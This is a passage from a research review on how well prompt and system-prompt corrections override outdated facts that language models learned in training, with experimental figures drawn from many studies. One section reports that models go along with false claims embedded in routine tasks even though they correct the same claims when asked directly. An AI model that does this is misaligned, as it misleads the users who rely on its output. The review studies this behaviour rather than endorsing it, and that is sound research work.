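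As a test of whether the stored version remains readable while the prompt contradicts it, the study is indirect. The probe predicts which source the model will follow, and it could do so even if the old function's name had left no trace in the state. A stronger test would recover that name from the states behind replies that correctly avoid it. (Other probes test whether a model treats a claim in its prompt as true, which is a separate matter from whether the old fact remains active.)

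Knockouts and similar interventions provide causal evidence, but they can miss part of the mechanism. *Where Knowledge Collides* notes that its interventions covered only attention heads and left the feed-forward layers largely unexamined. Most of the causal experiments used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, prompts of a few sentences and answers of a few words, whereas a deployed chatbot may be many times larger and read a system prompt of several thousand words. Li, Chen and Tong tested only base models, which have had no chat training.

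### Corrections that repeat the error

A correction often repeats the information it corrects. For example, a developer might give both the old and new numbers for a helpline in the system prompt, which puts the old number into the context of every conversation.

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) studied what happens when a text states something and then takes it back. Most of the experiments used sentences that mislead a reader at first, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". The deer initially looks like the object of "hunted", until "ran" rules this out. A model calculates its states for "the deer" before it reaches "ran" and never revises them, and later words can still attend to them. In all 22 models tested on the main set of sentences, the abandoned reading made similar structures more likely in later text, though in one model the effect was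 too small to distinguish from zero. In the two largest models tested, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, replacing the states for the noun phrase with states calculated under the correct reading removed nearly all of this effect.

Ding then tested explicit corrections with 200 short texts built from ten templates. In one, a note gives the day of a meeting as Thursday and then corrects it to Monday. The text continues "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding measured the log-odds of Thursday against Monday.

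Mentioning Thursday could make the model more likely to predict it, whatever the sentence says. The first sentence of the control therefore says that a dinner, instead of the meeting, is on Thursday, and the rest stays the same. Relative to this control, the prediction still shifted towards the old value by 0.6 to 2.3 nats in eight of nine models.

A pull of 0.6 nats multiplies the odds of the wrong value by about 1.8, and a pull of 2.3 nats multiplies them by about 10. If the odds of a model saying Monday rather than Thursday would otherwise be 99 to 1, a pull of 2.3 nats would reduce them to about 10 to 1, and the model would say Thursday about 9% of the time. Because the pull is a shift in the odds, it doesn't mean that these models usually gave the wrong day.

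The ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved away from the withdrawn value by 2.2 nats. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B showed a pull towards it of about 1.4 nats, so chat training may sometimes teach a model to avoid a withdrawn value. But the only other chat-trained model in this experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed a pull towards it of 1.8 nats, and two models are too few to show how a typical chatbot would behave.

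To find how the old value reached the answer, Ding used attention knockout, which prevents chosen positions from attending to others in every layer. Blocking the answer's attention to the correcting sentence increased the pull in all nine models, as expected if the method works. Blocking its attention to the original statement left the pull intact in six models. In those six, the pull vanished only when Ding stopped every later position from attending to that statement. The old value had reached the answer indirectly, through the model's internal states at the words in between, including those of the correction itself. In the other three models, including the 70-billion-parameter one, a large part of the information about the old value came directly from the original statement.

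In Ding's experiment, the wrong value was only in the context, because the models had no stored belief about an invented meeting. The experiment therefore measures the harm from repeating an error in a prompt and can't show how strongly an outdated fact from training persists. With a real outdated fact, the two effects might combine, because the old answer would be in both the weights and the prompt. The templates are also artificial, and one of Ding's advance predictions about the mechanism failed when swapping in states from a version that labelled the original statement a mistake beforehand removed little of the pull toward the wrong value.

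Developers can avoid some of this by giving only the new value. If the prompt states the old value and later withdraws it, the model still reads the old value, which can make it more likely to repeat it. Anthropic had a reason to name NEDA in its helpline sentence, though, since the sentence has to tell Claude which recommendation to stop making.

### Instructions that name the unwanted item

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) describes a similar problem, in which a developer wants a model to avoid one topic and discuss a specified alternative. The paper observes that mentioning the unwanted topic in the prompt makes a model more likely to bring it up, even when the prompt forbids it. Later studies have measured how often this happens and tried to find the cause.

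In the most detailed study, *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. For example, the model was asked for the capital of France but forbidden to say "Paris". The higher the word's original probability, the more often the model used it anyway, from 5% of samples when that probability was below 0.2 to 44% when it was at least 0.8.

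Rana then split the prompts by whether the model's most likely answer obeyed the instruction. Among prompts where the model had strongly preferred the forbidden word, that word's initial probability was about 0.93 in both groups. The instruction cut it to 0.22 in the successes but only to 0.86 in the failures. The logit lens showed the word emerging in the last six of the model's 28 layers. In the successes it peaked around layer 25 and then declined, while in the failures it continued to rise. The successes are plausibly cases where an answer was active but not expressed, although the forbidden word also appeared in the prompt, so the activation may not have come from the weights alone.

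At the final layer, the feed-forward part raised the forbidden word's score by 9.7 in the successes and 12.4 in the failures, while attention lowered it by 1.2 and 0.8. To test whether these late states mattered, Rana replaced them with states from a run without the instruction. This made the word more likely in the successes, by up to 0.38, so the late states had been suppressing it. In the failures it made the word less likely, by up to 0.15, so the instruction had, if anything, made the forbidden word more likely there.

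Naming the forbidden word in the instruction explains only a minority of the failures. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures it lowered the probability noticeably but not enough, and in the rest it had little effect. The model attended more to the word than to the negation in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so Rana rejects the popular explanation that the model fails because it attends to the forbidden word and overlooks "do not". These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Rana reran every experiment after finding errors in the first version.

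Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models make better use of negation. They changed the false statement about a capital to say that the named city is *not* the capital. The share of prompts on which the largest Pythia model (12 billion parameters) preferred the named city then fell by 42 percentage points. The change made little difference in the smallest model (160 million parameters).

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) examines nine open models with up to 20 billion parameters to find the attention heads that raise the probability of a forbidden word. Each prompt told the model not to mention a word, then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The researchers report that the word's probability rebounded, most strongly when the added text covered a related topic, and attribute at least 80% of the rebound to about 15 to 20 heads, mostly in the middle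 layers. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound. Their main measure compares the word's probability with its level after the longest added texts, so some of the rebound may only reflect how recently the word appeared. Rana's comparison with a prompt that never names the word is more informative.

The effect on longer replies may be subtler. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that replies written under a ban on a concept were slightly closer to it in meaning than replies to prompts that never raised it, by 0.012 on their similarity scale. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. The concept was still easier to read from a model's internal states when the model was asked for it than when it was told to avoid it, so the ban did not backfire in the strong sense that the white-bear comparison suggests.

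A system-prompt correction should be easier to follow than Rana's instructions, which forbade the natural answer and offered no replacement. The helpline sentence supplies one, the Alliance's name, which attention heads can copy into the answer. To avoid naming the unwanted word, Rana suggests describing what the model should say or forbidding a broader category, but did not test either. These approaches would probably help most where the model had only a weak preference for the word, because naming it usually caused the failure in those cases. For an organisation that websites have recommended for two decades, the larger obstacle is probably the push from the feed-forward layers, which would remain even if the prompt never named the organisation.

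## How often a correction wins on a direct question

The simplest way to test a correction is to ask a model a question, add a statement that contradicts its answer, and ask again. Researchers do this with hundreds or thousands of questions and count how often the model switches to the statement's answer, keeps its own, or says something else. Most use false statements because they can invent one to contradict the model's answer to any question.

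Many papers report the result as a memorization ratio, which is the number of trained answers divided by the total number of trained and added answers. If a model gives the trained answer 20% of the time, the added answer 50% of the time and something else 30% of the time, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The ratio excludes answers that are neither trained nor added, so a model can have a low ratio and still give many wrong answers.

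### Why early studies disagreed

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) edited passages to replace the answer to a question with another name. For the question of whom the US fought in World War I, the edited passage said that the US declared war on Taiwan in 1917. They tested T5, an older model that they had trained further to answer questions from passages, and kept only questions that it had answered correctly before the edit. Models trained on the Natural Questions dataset still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on news questions up to 75% of the time.

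*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found much less resistance. The researchers had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting a wrong answer, instead of editing an old one. They discarded questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own supporting explanation, since the model had no firm answer to contradict. When models read two invented passages supporting the wrong answer and none supporting their original answer, the memorization ratio on questions about named entities was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2.

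According to Jeripity Venkata's summary in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models kept the trained answer about 47% of the time in the first study and followed the text about 96% of the time in the second. Results in both studies varied a lot by model and dataset, which these figures don't show. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference between the studies to swapped names, which leave a passage incoherent. Xie and colleagues had evidence for this, because the same chat models resisted edited passages. ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. when told that London, "USA's capital, has the Washington Monument".

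Training also accounts for some of the gap. Longpre and colleagues found that T5 relied more on memory when its training had paired questions with less relevant passages, presumably because it had learned that passages are often useless. Adding swapped passages to the training data cut the memorization ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training.

A one-line correction in a system prompt is usually coherent, so the second study is the better guide. But its ratios were low because the model saw evidence for only one answer. When Xie and colleagues supplied one passage for each answer, the ratio rose to 43% for ChatGPT and 65% for GPT-4. With two passages against the trained answer and one for it, GPT-4 still kept the trained answer about half the time. A chatbot with a search tool could easily see conflicting evidence too, if the system prompt says that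 NEDA's helpline has closed and the tool then fetches an old directory page that lists it.

The order of the passages also mattered in some models. Llama-2-7B's ratio was 33% when the passage supporting its trained answer came first and 83% when it came second. ChatGPT gave the first passage's answer slightly more often, and order barely affected GPT-4. Since a system prompt comes before any search results, a model like Llama-2-7B would tend to give the old directory page's answer.

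### A single contradicting sentence

Jeripity Venkata tested five newer chat models on 450 questions from PopQA, a dataset built from Wikidata. The questions formed three equal groups, based on the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Each model first answered a question on its own, such as who directed the film *Supercock* (Gus Trikonis). It then answered the same question after a false sentence naming David Nutter as the director.

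In another condition, the conversation already contained the model's first answer. The user then wrote "New source disagrees", gave the false sentence and repeated the question. In a later test on 100 questions, the models were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The whole study used 9,970 model calls. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

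| Model | Sentence alone | After committing to its own answer | After committing, least-viewed subjects | After committing, most-viewed subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
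| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

When the correction was a single sentence, four of the five models almost always answered with it. The exception, Llama 4 Maverick, did so for 95% of the sentences about the least-viewed subjects and 72% of those about the most-viewed. Some of its rejections were reasonable, because the study picked false answers at random from the same category as the true ones, and some were implausible. For example, in one sentence the father of the American senator Rand Paul was given as an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE.

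Every model accepted the false sentence less often after committing to an answer, though the drop was slight in Gemini. Telling GPT-5.5 what it had said earlier, in the same message as the false sentence, had much less effect, and it still accepted the false sentence 98.2% of the time. Jeripity Venkata concludes that a model's earlier answer competes with new information only when it appears as the model's own turn in the conversation. The wording may also have contributed, because only the two-turn version included a statement that a new source disagreed, and the study did not test the effect of that statement separately.

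After committing, DeepSeek gave neither answer in about a quarter of cases, so its low figure does not mean it kept its trained answer in all the remaining 47%.

The study has a single author, an independent researcher, and all the added statements were false. It also included questions that the models could not answer. Without any added text, GPT-5.5 was right on 62% of the questions and Claude on 52%, so many of the "trained answers" were mistakes or guesses. This probably makes the added sentences look more persuasive than they would be against well-established facts. When Llama was told what it had said earlier, it adopted the false answer on 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 57% of those it had got right.

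### Popular facts and changeable facts

After commitment, false sentences succeeded less often in all five models when their subjects had more page views. The statistical model uses log-odds, so it connects directly to the Bayesian account. Each 2.7-fold increase in page views moved the log-odds 0.38 to 0.50 nats towards the trained answer. At that rate, 100 times as many views would move them about 1.7 to 2.3 nats. The trend was weakest in Gemini, where it disappeared in some of the checks that counted evasive answers differently.

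Page views only approximate how often the training text repeated a fact, but Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern with older models. When GPT-4 was given one passage supporting each answer, it kept the answer from its training about 80% of the time on the most popular questions.

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined a different property, whether a fact tends to change. Their dataset covers static, temporal and disputable facts, and they measured how far a contradicting passage shifted the range of answers a model might give. Augenstein, a co-author, reports that passages moved models less on changeable facts than on static ones, and that changeability predicted resistance better than popularity did. Developers would want the opposite, because changeable facts are the ones that need updating. According to Jeripity Venkata, how much context moved the models correlated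 at −0.27 with changeability over time and −0.10 with popularity. Both correlations are fairly weak.

Jeripity Venkata tried to reproduce the finding by counting how often people had edited each subject's Wikidata entry. The counts predicted nothing once the analysis included page views. This result doesn't refute the earlier one, because PopQA mostly covers facts that do not change, such as a film's director or a book's author, and people edit an entry for many reasons unrelated to the fact in question. Popularity may matter more among stable facts, as Jeripity Venkata suggests, while changeability may matter more in a set that mixes stable and changeable facts.

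The two accounts could give different predictions for the NEDA helpline. The helpline was well known, so the account based on popularity predicts strong resistance to a correction. Its status changed only once, when it closed after two decades, so the account based on how often a fact has changed would predict little resistance.

### Facts that really changed

Models may follow a true correction more often than a false one, since it usually makes more sense. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) compared the two using 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. When the document supplied with a question was right and the model's own answer was wrong, six models followed the document 79% to 90% of the time and kept their own answer 4% to 7% of the time. When the document was wrong and the model was right, they followed the document 31% to 63% of the time.

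Some of that difference may come from confidence. A model probably assigns lower probabilities to its wrong answers than to its right ones, and Wu and colleagues found that models followed documents less often as the probability of their original answer rose. But a model may assign a very high probability to an outdated answer, which can make that answer harder to correct.

Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, tested this case more directly. They used Wikidata to collect about 2,350 facts that changed in 2025, such as an athlete's team or the holder of an office, and a similar number of stable facts, such as birthplaces. They tested eight open models, seven of which had a knowledge cutoff before 2025. Each question came with a few sentences that another model had written from the subject's Wikipedia page. For the stable facts, these sentences supported a false answer.

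Without the paragraph, the seven models with reported scores answered 4% to 12% of the questions about changed facts correctly. With it, the eight models correctly answered between 51.5% (GPT-OSS-20B) and 83.2% (a small Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1).

This is well below the roughly 98% success rate of a lone false sentence with Claude and GPT-5.5, but the instructions were less favourable because they told the model to evaluate the paragraph critically and not to "default to using the context just because it's provided". Developers would normally present a correction as settled.

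On the questions about changed facts that GPT-OSS-120B had got wrong without help, it gave the new answer 61% of the time after reading the paragraph and repeated its earlier answer 14% of the time. The remaining quarter of its answers matched neither. Llama-3.3-70B repeated its earlier answer 10% of the time, and the six smaller models did so 1% to 7% of the time. Counting every answer that differs from the correction as outdated would therefore overstate how often models repeat the old fact.

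Adding today's date and the model's knowledge cutoff to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on changed facts from 51.5% to 63.8%. Also asking the model to consider whether the answer changes over time raised it to 71.6%. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 63.7% to 74.5% with both additions. Two other models gained less, and the remaining two given these prompts gained nothing or got slightly worse. The date and cutoff are easy for a developer to include and seem worth testing.

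None of this made the models much better at telling a plausible update from an impossible one. With the standard prompt, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 57.8% of the false paragraphs about stable facts, close to the 63.7% of true updates it answered correctly. When asked to think about change, it still accepted 57.5% of the false paragraphs. Its written reasoning then mentioned changeability far more often, but this had little effect on whether it rejected a false birthplace. A model that accepts a correction may therefore just be accepting whatever the text says.

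Wallat and colleagues also tested the models with false paragraphs about the changed facts, which allows a rough check of the claim that changeable facts are harder to override. Six of the eight models accepted fewer false paragraphs about changeable facts than about stable ones, but the gap was only 1 to 5 percentage points in five of them and 14 points in GPT-OSS-20B. The other two models showed the opposite. These results weakly support the finding in *DYNAMICQA*. The false paragraphs about changed facts also described events after most of the models' cutoffs, which may have made the models less likely to accept them.

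### What the user asks for

The instructions had the largest effect in the three-regimes study. When told to answer only from the document, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed it on 6% to 12% of questions, although it was still in their context.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, studied this effect with longer passages and questions that had more than one defensible answer. They repeatedly asked each of six models to choose an answer. When a model chose consistently, they gave it a passage that supported its answer, or a plausible or implausible passage that contradicted it. The model then had to copy a sentence from the passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from its own knowledge, or combine the two. In another task, it read both supporting and contradicting passages.

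Passages that contradicted the model's knowledge made little difference when it only had to copy. They lowered accuracy most when GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge. In that case, accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible passage that disagreed, and 33.7% with a plausible one that disagreed. So telling a model to rely on what it knows does not reliably prevent plausible text from misleading it.

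The tasks differed, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the 6% for GPT-5.5. Jeripity Venkata used one false sentence and an explicit warning about errors, while Sun and colleagues used realistic passages on questions where sources disagree. Those passages are closer to a good correction, because a good correction is plausible and often true.

Models also did not always follow instructions to rely on the passage. Qwen2.5-14B scored 87.4% when the passage agreed with it and 70.2% when a plausible passage contradicted it. More forceful wording did not reliably help. Changing "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" raised Mistral-7B's average score across the tasks from 45.7 to 49.5, but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 45.2 to 30.8.

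Repeating the contradicting passage generally made models rely on it more. In the task with passages supporting both answers, a correct response had to report both. Repetition raised the share of errors in which models gave only the contradicting answer from about 23% to 48%. A developer could strengthen a correction by repeating it, but repetition across several retrieved pages would also strengthen an outdated claim.

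The instruction experiments also give some evidence that the old fact survives, because Claude could return to its trained answer while the false sentence was still in its context. They don't show that the trained answer was active when Claude went along with the false sentence. Claude may have recalled it only when instructed to, and counting correct answers can't show whether it did.

The count also doesn't show how close each result was, because Jeripity Venkata used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. When the added answer won, it may have been only slightly more likely than the trained one.

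Using a second model to mark the answers can also introduce errors. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes rejected answers for contradicting its own knowledge, even though they matched the answer key. On 50 examples, its agreement with human markers was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the humans. A marker with the same outdated information as the model being tested could count a successful correction as an error.

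### From documents to system prompts

Most of these results come from tests that placed text next to a question. Jeripity Venkata used no system prompt and put the false sentence in the user's message. Longpre and colleagues' T5 models had no separate system and user roles. The published prompts in *When Facts Change* and *Task Matters* put the instructions, passage and question in one block, with no role specified. None of these four studies compares the same fact in the system prompt and in the user's message, so they don't isolate the effect of the role itself.

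There are two reasons to expect a correction in the system prompt to do better. Companies commonly train chat models to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's, and the model reads the correction before it has given the old answer. The lone-sentence results, at 98% to 99% for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, are therefore a closer match than the results from after the model has given the old answer. A correction that a developer adds halfway through a conversation would be weaker.

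A correction in a system prompt will probably win less often than the sentence in the three-regimes study did, mainly because it may be far from the question. In the study, the sentence came immediately before the question, whereas a system prompt may contain thousands of words on unrelated subjects. Augenstein reports that models follow long contexts less faithfully. The user's wording can also make the correction less likely to win. Someone who writes "from what you know, what's the number for NEDA's helpline?" is asking for stored knowledge and also naming the old answer, the helpline.

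Augenstein also cautions that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject what they read. In her group's work with real web documents, models made more use of fact-checking pages, probably because these pages are assertive and direct. A short, direct correction shares these qualities, but a separate test is needed to show whether they still help when the correction comes several thousand words before the question.

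Even a reliable figure for system prompts would be an average over many facts. A 99% success rate means the correction failed on about one question in a hundred, and with greedy decoding it will generally fail on the same question each time. Anthropic therefore can't infer from the average whether its helpline sentence is one of the failures. To find out, its testers would have to ask about eating-disorder support many times, in many wordings. They would also have to test tasks that require longer reasoning, because a model that can state a correction when asked directly may still fail to use it there.

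## Whether a correction holds in reasoning, tasks and long conversations

A correction gives a model one fact, but other facts depend on it. For example, Mark Rutte succeeded Jens Stoltenberg as secretary general of NATO in October 2024. If a model finished training before then, and its system prompt includes only the fact that Rutte now holds the post, some of the model's other answers should change too.

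| Question | Answer from training | Answer after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Who is NATO's secretary general? | Jens Stoltenberg | Mark Rutte |
| Which country does the secretary general come from? | Norway | The Netherlands |
| Which party did the secretary general lead? | Labour Party (Norway) | VVD (the Netherlands) |
| Who held the post previously? | Anders Fogh Rasmussen | Jens Stoltenberg |
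| Who held the post in 2020? | Jens Stoltenberg | Jens Stoltenberg |

The correction supplies only the first answer, the name of the current office-holder. To get the country right, the model has to combine that name with what its weights store about Rutte, a former Dutch prime minister. But years of news reports also linked the office directly to Norway. The correction doesn't contradict that link, and the model can use it without recalling a name. The question about the previous holder is difficult for a different reason. Stoltenberg is the outdated answer to the first question but the right answer to this one, so a model that merely avoided his name would get it wrong.

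Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, measured this gap while developing a way to train the effect of a prompt into a model's weights. They put changed facts into the prompts of two small Qwen3 models. Both answered direct questions about the new facts correctly every time. On questions that required a further inference, the standard model scored 67.1% and the version trained to reason at length scored 60.9%. Some of these errors may be unrelated to the old fact, because a model can apply the correction that Rutte holds the post but lack the information about his party.

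Language models can have difficulty combining a stored fact with one in the prompt, even when the two don't conflict. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, hid a sentence about a person's favourite thing in a long text. Llama-3.1-8B found it 98.8% of the time when the question matched the sentence, but 67.5% of the time when the question named only a book and the model had to recall its author first. Qwen2.5-72B scored 97.8% on the harder version, so not all models have this weakness.

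Prompting may still be a better option than editing the model's weights. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that models handled the consequences of a changed fact better when the fact was stated in the prompt than when it was added by the weight-editing methods tested.

### Reasoning with several updated facts

In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test called TRACK to study longer chains of reasoning. Its 1,500 questions are split equally between Wikidata facts, programming tasks that depend on particular versions of software libraries, and multi-step mathematics. One question is where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born. Keir Starmer was prime minister at the time, but a model with an older cutoff might start from Rishi Sunak.

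The researchers split each question into the facts needed to answer it, about four on average for the Wikidata questions. They asked each model about each fact ten times and counted the fact as known if the most common answer was correct. The model then attempted the full question, with and without a list of the facts it had got wrong. It passed if its final answer was right and its reasoning included every required fact. The table gives the percentage of Wikidata questions that each model passed.

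| Model | No updates | Its missing facts for that question | Its missing facts for all 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 5.3 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5 | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5 | 83.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 7.7 | 80.5 | 58.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3 | 77.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| o4-mini | not reported separately | 79.6 | 78.2 |

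The updates helped the Qwen and GPT models a great deal but hardly affected the Llama models. This is surprising because other Llama models usually followed a contradicting sentence when answering direct questions. The prompt format may be part of the reason. Adding hundreds of facts that belonged to other questions hurt all three Qwen models but left the two OpenAI models almost unchanged, so developers using a small model have a reason to keep their list of corrections short.

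In programming and mathematics, the updates made less difference. GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 35.9% to 36.8% in programming and from 79.3% to 86.4% in mathematics. Missing facts were often not the main obstacle. In programming, o4-mini's reasoning included every required fact 77.0% of the time, but only 40.6% of its attempts also produced a working program.

Feng and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that supplying correct facts can make performance worse than supplying none. When they added only the missing facts for one question, no model's pass rate fell by more than 1.6 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The largest drops came in tests where they also switched on longer reasoning. In mathematics, Qwen-3 4B's pass rate fell from 63.0% to 36.5% under those conditions, but its share of right answers rose from 74.1% to 87.5%. The model solved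 more problems but stated fewer of the required facts where the marker could find them.

The strict pass mark catches cases where a model reasons from an outdated fact but still gives the right answer, which counting right answers would miss. For example, a model asked where the president's spouse was born can reason from a former president and still be correct if the old and new presidents' spouses were born in the same place.

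Feng and colleagues found that 8% to 15% of individual facts were the first point at which the reasoning failed, depending on the type of question. Another 8% to 32% were missing after an earlier failure. Some failures involved facts the model had already learned, so outdated knowledge can't explain them all. Errors also accumulate over long chains. If a model handles each step correctly 95% of the time and errors are independent, it completes a four-step chain correctly only 81% of the time.

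### Tasks that take the old fact for granted

Users often rely on a fact without asking about it. Someone might paste in a draft leaflet that lists NEDA's helpline and ask Claude to improve the wording. Claude would then have to notice that the helpline information is outdated while editing the text.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when a later detail in a long conversation history makes an earlier one outdated, using 400 scenarios. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The researchers then asked whether the user still cycled, requested a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", or asked for a commuting plan without mentioning cycling or the injury. The best system in the main comparison of existing models got 55.2% right overall, and models often accepted the outdated assumption in the request. This is harder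 than applying a plain correction, because nobody states that the old arrangement has ended. The old and new information are both in the context, so the errors don't show that knowledge stored in the model overrides the context.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, wrote 300 false claims and presented each one both alone and inside a routine task. The task included background, a required output format, and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments. The suppression rate in the table is the share of claims that a model corrected when they stood alone but went along with inside a task.

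| Model | Corrected alone (%) | Corrected inside a task (%) | Suppression rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3 | 10.0 | 89.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7 | 15.0 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 13.7 | 82.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0 | 17.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3 | 50.7 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0 | 52.3 | 46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0 | 68.3 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7 | 79.7 | 19.3 |

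These rates probably overstate the risk in any single request. The researchers prepared up to ten versions of the task for each claim and report that models typically took one to four attempts to comply, which suggests they counted a claim as suppressed if any version succeeded. The task also discouraged extra comments, so the models were partly following instructions.

This study shows that a task can keep information out of a reply even though the model readily uses the same information when asked directly. A developer's correction might fail in the same way in the leaflet example, though Chen and colleagues didn't test that. Their study can't show that outdated facts survive a correction, because the stored knowledge was right and the text in the context was wrong, which is the reverse of a system-prompt correction.

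To find out whether the models still registered the errors, the researchers compared how Qwen3.5-9B processed 134 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same false claim, but the model corrected it in one and accepted it in the other. The model's internal states at the words of the claim were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer (1 means they point in the same direction). Claims whose words the model rated as less probable when they stood alone also tended to be rated as less probable inside a task, with a correlation of 0.96.

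Attention from the last position in the prompt to the claim was about 0.6 times as strong inside a task as outside one in early layers, and more than twice as strong in late layers. The internal states that led to correcting and complying differed most clearly in the middle layers, before attention returned to the claim. Chen and colleagues infer that the model detects the error, but its compliance is determined before it can use that information.

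The similarity figures are weak evidence that the model recognises the claim as false, because the claim is worded identically in both prompts and its states should be similar either way. A comparison with true claims would be more informative. The researchers got better evidence by shifting the middle-layer states in the direction associated with correcting, which raised the share of test claims that Qwen3.5-9B corrected from 0% to 58.2%. The shift contained no facts about any particular claim, so those must have come from the model.

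Models can suppress an answer they learned in training without being given a task. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which adding a passage, even an irrelevant one, led six models to disregard that answer in more than 60% of cases.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The 2024 US election isn't a fair forecasting test for a model whose training data includes the result, so some researchers who test forecasting tell the model to answer as if its knowledge ended earlier. These experiments come close to directly testing whether an instruction can make a model answer as if it had never learned something.

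*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether a prompt could make DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. On facts that had changed, such as who was president, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. On words that had acquired new meanings, such as "TikTok", their definitions moved towards the older sense about 70% of the time. But when a later event affected the answer without appearing in the question, they succeeded only 19.2% of the time. For example, a model with a pretend cutoff of 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 came after the cutoff.

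Models trained to reason did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, depending on the prompt. A reasoning model can work out that the pandemic came after 2018 and exclude its effects. If that is how they succeeded, they had to use the knowledge they were meant to lack, even when it didn't appear in the answer. A later paper, *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), reports that prompts built around recall also helped most on indirect questions.

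The tests of facts and indirect effects offered only two answers, one for each cutoff, which makes pretending easier. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a test that is harder to pass by pretending. It gave nine models 477 forecasting questions that had already been settled, some before every model's cutoff and some after, and told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If the instruction worked, they should have forecast both groups of questions about equally well.

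The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups. It closed 91% on business questions but 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the news covers elections and wars so heavily. Popular facts are similarly harder to correct than less popular ones.

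The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on questions settled in late 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23. A comparison of two models isn't conclusive, but difficulty alone would not produce this reversal.

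Asking the models to write out their reasoning made little further difference once the instruction was in place. Models trained to reason had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067), even though 98.8% of their written reasoning didn't mention anything after the pretend cutoff. So if a model's reasoning never mentions an old fact, a developer still can't conclude that the fact has stopped influencing the model.

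A correction requires less of the model than this, because it supplies a new answer. The forecasting results are most relevant to questions that the correction affects only indirectly, where the model has no new answer to copy. Some benchmark designers have stopped relying on such instructions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) has models predict events in newly generated simulated worlds, so the outcomes can't already be in their weights.

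### Many turns later

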